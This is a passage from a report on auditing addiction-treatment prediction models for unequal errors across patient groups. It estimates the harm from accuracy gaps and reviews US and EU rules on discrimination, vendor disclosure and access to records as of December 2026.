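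The doctor could catch the error by looking at the prescriptions behind the score and phoning the previous doctor. If a lower dose still seems sensible, the doctor and Ruth can agree on a slow taper. If Ruth does have opioid use disorder, she needs treatment, which refusing the prescription does not provide.

### An estimate of harm per 1,000 patients

The evidence on medication allows a rough calculation of what a gap in missed cases could do. Take 1,000 patients on buprenorphine in the group for which the model works less well:

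extra deaths = patients with the outcome × gap in missed cases × share of decisions that follow the model × chance that the missed help would have kept the patient in treatment × years of treatment lost × extra deaths per year out of treatment

The calculation assumes that

- 500 of the 1,000 patients have the outcome
- the model misses 20 percentage points more of them than in the other group, close to the 23-point racial gap in Wang and colleagues' most accurate dropout model
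- each patient who loses treatment loses half a year of it
- a year out of treatment adds 12.3 overdose deaths per 1,000 patients, the unadjusted difference in Rhode Island
- when staff ignore the model, they treat both groups equally.

The gap means the model misses 500 × 0.20 = 100 extra patients. In the first use, the clinic phones patients who are likely to drop out, and a call keeps one in ten of them in treatment. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because Chambers and colleagues note that few methods of improving retention have good supporting evidence. In the second use, the clinic gives scarce places to patients who are likely to stay, so every missed patient loses treatment.

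| Use of the model | Decisions that follow it | Patients who lose treatment | Extra overdoses, fatal or not | Extra overdose deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | All | 10 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Phone calls | Half | 5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Scarce places | All | 100 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Scarce places | Half | 50 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

For example, the number of deaths in the first row is 500 × 0.20 × 1 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.0123 = 0.06, or about one death for every 16,000 patients. The same gap causes ten times as much harm when the model is used to decide who gets treatment as when it is used to decide who gets a call.

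Ignoring the model half the time halves the harm only if staff are fair without it. Suppose the model has a gap of 20 points. If the staff's own judgment has a gap of 10 points, the combined gap is 15 points, and the harm falls by only a quarter. If their own gap is 30 points, the combined gap is 25 points, and the harm increases.

The estimate also depends on the death rates used. The difference Sordo and colleagues found for buprenorphine was 5.2 deaths from any cause per 1,000 person-years, with a margin of error that includes zero. Using that figure would lower the estimate from 0.6 deaths to about 0.26. Using their figure for methadone, 24.9, would raise it to 1.2. The calculation also leaves out pain, lost work and lost trust, which have no agreed rates.

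In the second use, the missed patient's place goes to someone else. If that person benefits as much, the gap shifts deaths from one group to another without changing the total, which is still unfair to the group with more deaths.

### The comparison with clinicians' own judgment

These figures do not show that a clinic would do better without a model, because clinicians also make unequal decisions. Studies described earlier found racial gaps in who received buprenorphine after an overdose and in opioid doses in hospital, with no model involved. *How deep-rooted medical bias creates deadly consequences for addiction patients* (Mann, 2026) reports that many doctors and nurses still view people with addiction with suspicion and hostility.

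Current care also fails many patients in every group. *Methadone Dose and Patient-Directed Discharge in Hospitalized Patients With Opioid Use Disorder* reports that only 15 to 20 percent of hospital patients with opioid use disorder receive methadone or buprenorphine during their stay. Patients with the disorder leave before treatment is complete in 10 to 20 percent of hospital stays, compared with 1 to 2 percent for other patients. Those who leave early often cite untreated pain and withdrawal.

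A model can widen the gap between two groups and still help the group it serves less well. Suppose counselors working alone identify 30 percent of the homeless patients who will drop out and 40 percent of the housed patients who will, while a model identifies 50 and 70 percent. The gap doubles from 10 to 20 points, but if 500 homeless patients will drop out, the model finds 250 of them instead of 150. If the clinic has enough staff to call every patient the model flags, it should prefer the model while trying to narrow its gap.

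That argument works less well for restrictions. If a model finds more of the patients who misuse opioids but also wrongly flags more who don't, the wrongly flagged patients gain nothing from the extra cases it finds. For restrictions, an audit should compare how many patients doctors wrongly refuse with and without the score.

Wang et al. and Kursuncu et al. each compared models with one another, but neither team asked counselors to predict the same patients' outcomes. We therefore don't know whether their models are more or less biased than the staff who would use them.

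A model sold to many clinics can make the same mistake about a patient at all of them, whereas one counselor's prejudice affects that counselor's patients, who may be able to see someone else.

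## Who has to audit these models, and under which rules?

No US federal law requires a clinic to calculate parity ratios or compare error rates before it uses a prediction model. Federal law forbids clinics to discriminate through such a model by race, sex, age or disability, but it doesn't list income, insurance or housing. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Who | Main rules | Duty to compare patient groups |
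|---|---|---|
| Clinic with federal funding | Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | None, but it must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination |
| Vendor of certified health records | Federal certification rules | Must disclose fairness information until December 28, 2026 |
| Vendor of other software | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, if the software is a medical device | No general duty |
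| Health insurer | Section 1557 if it receives federal money, and state insurance law | Depends on the state |

### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The idea behind the rule predates its numerical threshold. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company had not shown that they predicted job performance. The Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act forbids such requirements, whatever the employer intended, unless they relate to the job. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, to distinguish it from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race or another protected characteristic.

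*Griggs* set no numerical cut-off. The 80 percent figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the Guidelines in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the Guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. This last exception might well apply to an audit result based on two selected patients out of seven.

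In hiring, a low ratio is only the first step in an inquiry. According to Mondaq, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must then do a study to show that the procedure is related to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The nearest medical equivalent is whether the label measures what the patient needs, but no federal health regulation sets out how to prove that or adopts the 0.80 cut-off. The ratio of 0.50 that Kursuncu and colleagues report for self-paying patients has no legal effect by itself.

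The Guidelines may not last much longer even in hiring. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed them from its own hiring regulations, effective July 31. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines and, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, has sent the proposal to the White House for review. National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. On that timetable, the Guidelines are still in force in December 2026.

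The legal opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't overrule *Griggs*. Congress also added disparate impact to the employment statute in 1991, so a job applicant can still sue on that basis.

### Clinics and the health nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 applies to any health program that receives federal financial assistance, which includes clinics that accept Medicaid. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, extends it to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers anything a clinic uses to support clinical decisions, from software to a paper flowchart for triage. A model that helps decide who gets a residential place would count as such a tool. It is less clear whether a model that only ranks patients for reminder calls would count, because a clinic might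 regard that as scheduling.

Under the regulation, a clinic must not discriminate through such a tool. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect in May 2025.

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the affected provisions in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) and confirms that the rest remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so it still applies.

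The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, which is a weakness. Wang and colleagues' original dropout models used race and age, so a clinic using one would have to identify it and try to reduce the risk of discrimination. If a developer removed every protected characteristic from the inputs, the clinic would no longer have that duty, although the general ban would still apply. But removing race can leave much of the racial gap in place, as it did in those models.

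"Reasonable efforts" also has no numerical definition. A large hospital might satisfy the regulation by comparing error rates by race each year, and a small clinic might satisfy it by asking the vendor for its test results and keeping the answer on file.

Enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations on federally funded programs. Patients have little chance of bringing these cases themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law on race in federally funded programs. Courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 gives patients a broader right to sue.

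A clinic is therefore unlikely to face federal action at present just because its model produces more false alarms for Black patients. Its legal risk is greater if the model gives two otherwise identical patients different scores because one is Black, which is closer to disparate treatment.

### Income, insurance and housing

Section 1557 protects none of these three characteristics. Suppose Paul, the self-paying patient from the previous section, gets six weeks of counseling because a model predicts a short stay, while a Medicaid patient with the same needs gets sixteen. Paul has no claim under Section 1557 unless the difference also reflects a protected characteristic. The law therefore covers the length-of-stay audit's findings on race, but mostly doesn't cover its clearest financial finding, the gap between payers.

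Homelessness can overlap with protected characteristics. If a clinic's homeless patients are more often Black or disabled than its other patients, a rule that disadvantages homeless people also disadvantages those groups. But this is a disparate-impact argument, and federal agencies now avoid such arguments.

Addiction can count as a disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally excludes people who currently use illegal drugs, but providers of health care or drug rehabilitation can't refuse those services to someone otherwise entitled to them because of current drug use. This exception could matter if a clinic used a relapse prediction to turn patients away, but it would not help a patient who lost a place because of a low income.

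### What vendors have to disclose

Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health record software have had to provide 31 pieces of information, called "source attributes", about the predictive tools they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the subjects covered, including who built and paid for a tool, its intended population, its training data, its performance and the plan for monitoring it. The attributes also include measures of fairness, where the developer has them. In a letter opposing repeal of the requirement, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to a nutrition label.

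HHS finalized the repeal in October 2026 as part of the HTI-5 rule. The repeal removes the model cards and the related duty to manage a tool's risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives December 28, 2026 as the main effective date, so the requirements apply for a few more weeks. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. These rules never applied directly to companies that sell standalone retention models.

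The government justified the repeal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the subject opposed the repeal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not bedside clinicians. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion, but doesn't show what the model cards cost. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others.

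The FDA regulates only some of these models. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyze medical images, and clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. A short checklist of risk factors could qualify for this exemption, but an unexplained score from hundreds of combined decision trees would be less likely to. The FDA relaxed its guidance on some of these tools in January 2026. Even for software that counts as a device, no FDA rule sets a minimum parity ratio or a maximum gap in error rates.

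A hospital can still demand the same information in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system has the bargaining power to do this, but an outpatient program with four counselors may not.

### Insurers and coverage decisions

Section 1557 also binds health insurers that receive federal money. Some states add their own rules. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers there may use AI in their reviews, but the tool must account for the patient's own circumstances and must not discriminate, and state regulators can inspect it. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, in whole or in part. Colorado requires health insurers to test their algorithms and outside consumer data for unfair discrimination, by race among other characteristics,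 and to manage that risk.

These laws address the danger that an insurer could approve fewer days of addiction treatment for a patient because a model predicts a short stay. But requiring a human to make the decision doesn't ensure that anyone compares decisions across groups of patients. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims directly, and these employers cover a large share of privately insured Americans.

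The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained records of Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorization (approval before treatment). The records illustrate what inspection can find. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and review by clinicians raised the approval rate to 84 percent, so the clinicians reversed about 58 percent of the AI's non-approvals (22 / 38). The government had also sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors without announcing it. The trial did not concern addiction treatment, and these figures don't show whether the errors affected one group more than others.

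### Are separate thresholds lawful?

A clinic that sets a different threshold for each racial group risks a claim of disparate treatment, since two patients with the same score can get different predictions solely because of race. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex. That ban doesn't cover medicine, but Title VI prohibits treating patients differently by race in federally funded programs.

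In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious admissions at two universities, one of them a private university covered by Title VI. The ruling doesn't settle whether a clinic may use race to correct a model's known errors, because it was not a medical case. A clinic could argue that it is using race to make predictions more accurate, not to give one group a preference. That argument would be weak for Wang and colleagues' dropout model, because separate thresholds did not improve its overall accuracy and made it miss many more of the Black patients who dropped out.

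Reweighing doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because it uses race to weight the training records and the finished model may still use race as an input. Section 92.210 requires clinics to reduce the risk of discrimination, but some of the most effective corrections depend on race. Better labels, richer data or a single new threshold for everyone carry less legal risk.

Clinics have more freedom to set separate thresholds by age, because the Age Discrimination Act allows some age distinctions that a program needs for its normal operation. They have the most freedom with housing status, because Section 1557 doesn't stop them from setting separate thresholds for homeless and housed patients. But the law also gives them the least reason to look for disparities between those two groups.

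### Access to addiction records

An auditor needs to know what happened to each patient, but a federal privacy rule, 42 CFR Part 2, restricts the use and sharing of patient records from federally assisted addiction programs. A program's own staff can use the records for their work. An outside auditor needs a legal basis, such as the patient's consent, a service contract that meets the rule's conditions, or the rule's provisions for audits and research.

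Revisions to 42 CFR Part 2, the federal confidentiality rule for addiction treatment records, make it easier to use those records in a fairness audit. Programs had to comply by February 2026. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations, which include quality checks. The rule still generally forbids using the records against a patient in legal proceedings without consent or a court order, so a fairness audit should not become a source of evidence for prosecutors.

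These protections can limit an audit. If patients who distrust the clinic refuse consent more often, an audit that relies on consent will underrepresent them. Publishing results for a group of seven patients could reveal who they are, so an auditor may have to merge or hide the small groups that most need attention. The clinic can keep the detailed table internal and publish a coarser version.

### The European approach

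The EU's AI Act regulates more of these systems in advance. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, also counts as high-risk. A retention model could fall into the first category if it guides treatment, and the second if a public agency uses it to allocate funded places. The Act also lists AI used for risk assessment and pricing in health insurance as high-risk.

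Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict safeguards. The Act sets no minimum parity ratio. Many public bodies must also assess a benefit-eligibility system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by property and social origin as well as race, so it comes closer to covering poverty than Section 1557.

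The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to benefit-eligibility systems from August 2, 2026 and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than December 2, 2027 and the second to no later than August 2, 2028. A developer should check the amended text before relying on the later dates.

### Should audits be mandatory?

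Supporters of mandatory audits can argue that little is disclosed voluntarily. Researchers found no public comparison of NarxCare's accuracy between patient groups, although clinicians in most states can see its scores. A clinic that buys a model usually lacks the training data and can't compare the model with a competitor's. A patient who never gets a phone call has no way of discovering that a model left them off the call list. The Medicare records also suggest that problems can stay hidden until an outsider forces disclosure.

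Cost is a serious objection, particularly for small providers. A clinic with 400 patients would pay for an audit that could detect only very large gaps. It might then mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that the model is fair.

A legal pass mark would also give vendors a reason to choose whatever passes. A vendor could sometimes raise a parity ratio just by predicting who leaves treatment instead of who stays, or equalize error rates by making more mistakes about the better-served group.

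New York City's experience supports the worry about box-ticking. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit, including selection-rate ratios, but it doesn't set a ratio they must meet. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but the law lets employers decide that for themselves, so outsiders can't tell which employers are breaking it.

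These objections are stronger against a fixed ratio than against disclosure. Regulators could require vendors to pool results from many clinics and publish error rates by group, with margins of error and no pass mark. Clinics would then only have to record what staff did after each flag, which the vendor can't know. The duty to audit could also depend on how a model is used. An expensive audit may not be justified for a model that triggers phone calls, but the case for one is much stronger if patients could lose their medication or their place in treatment because of the model.
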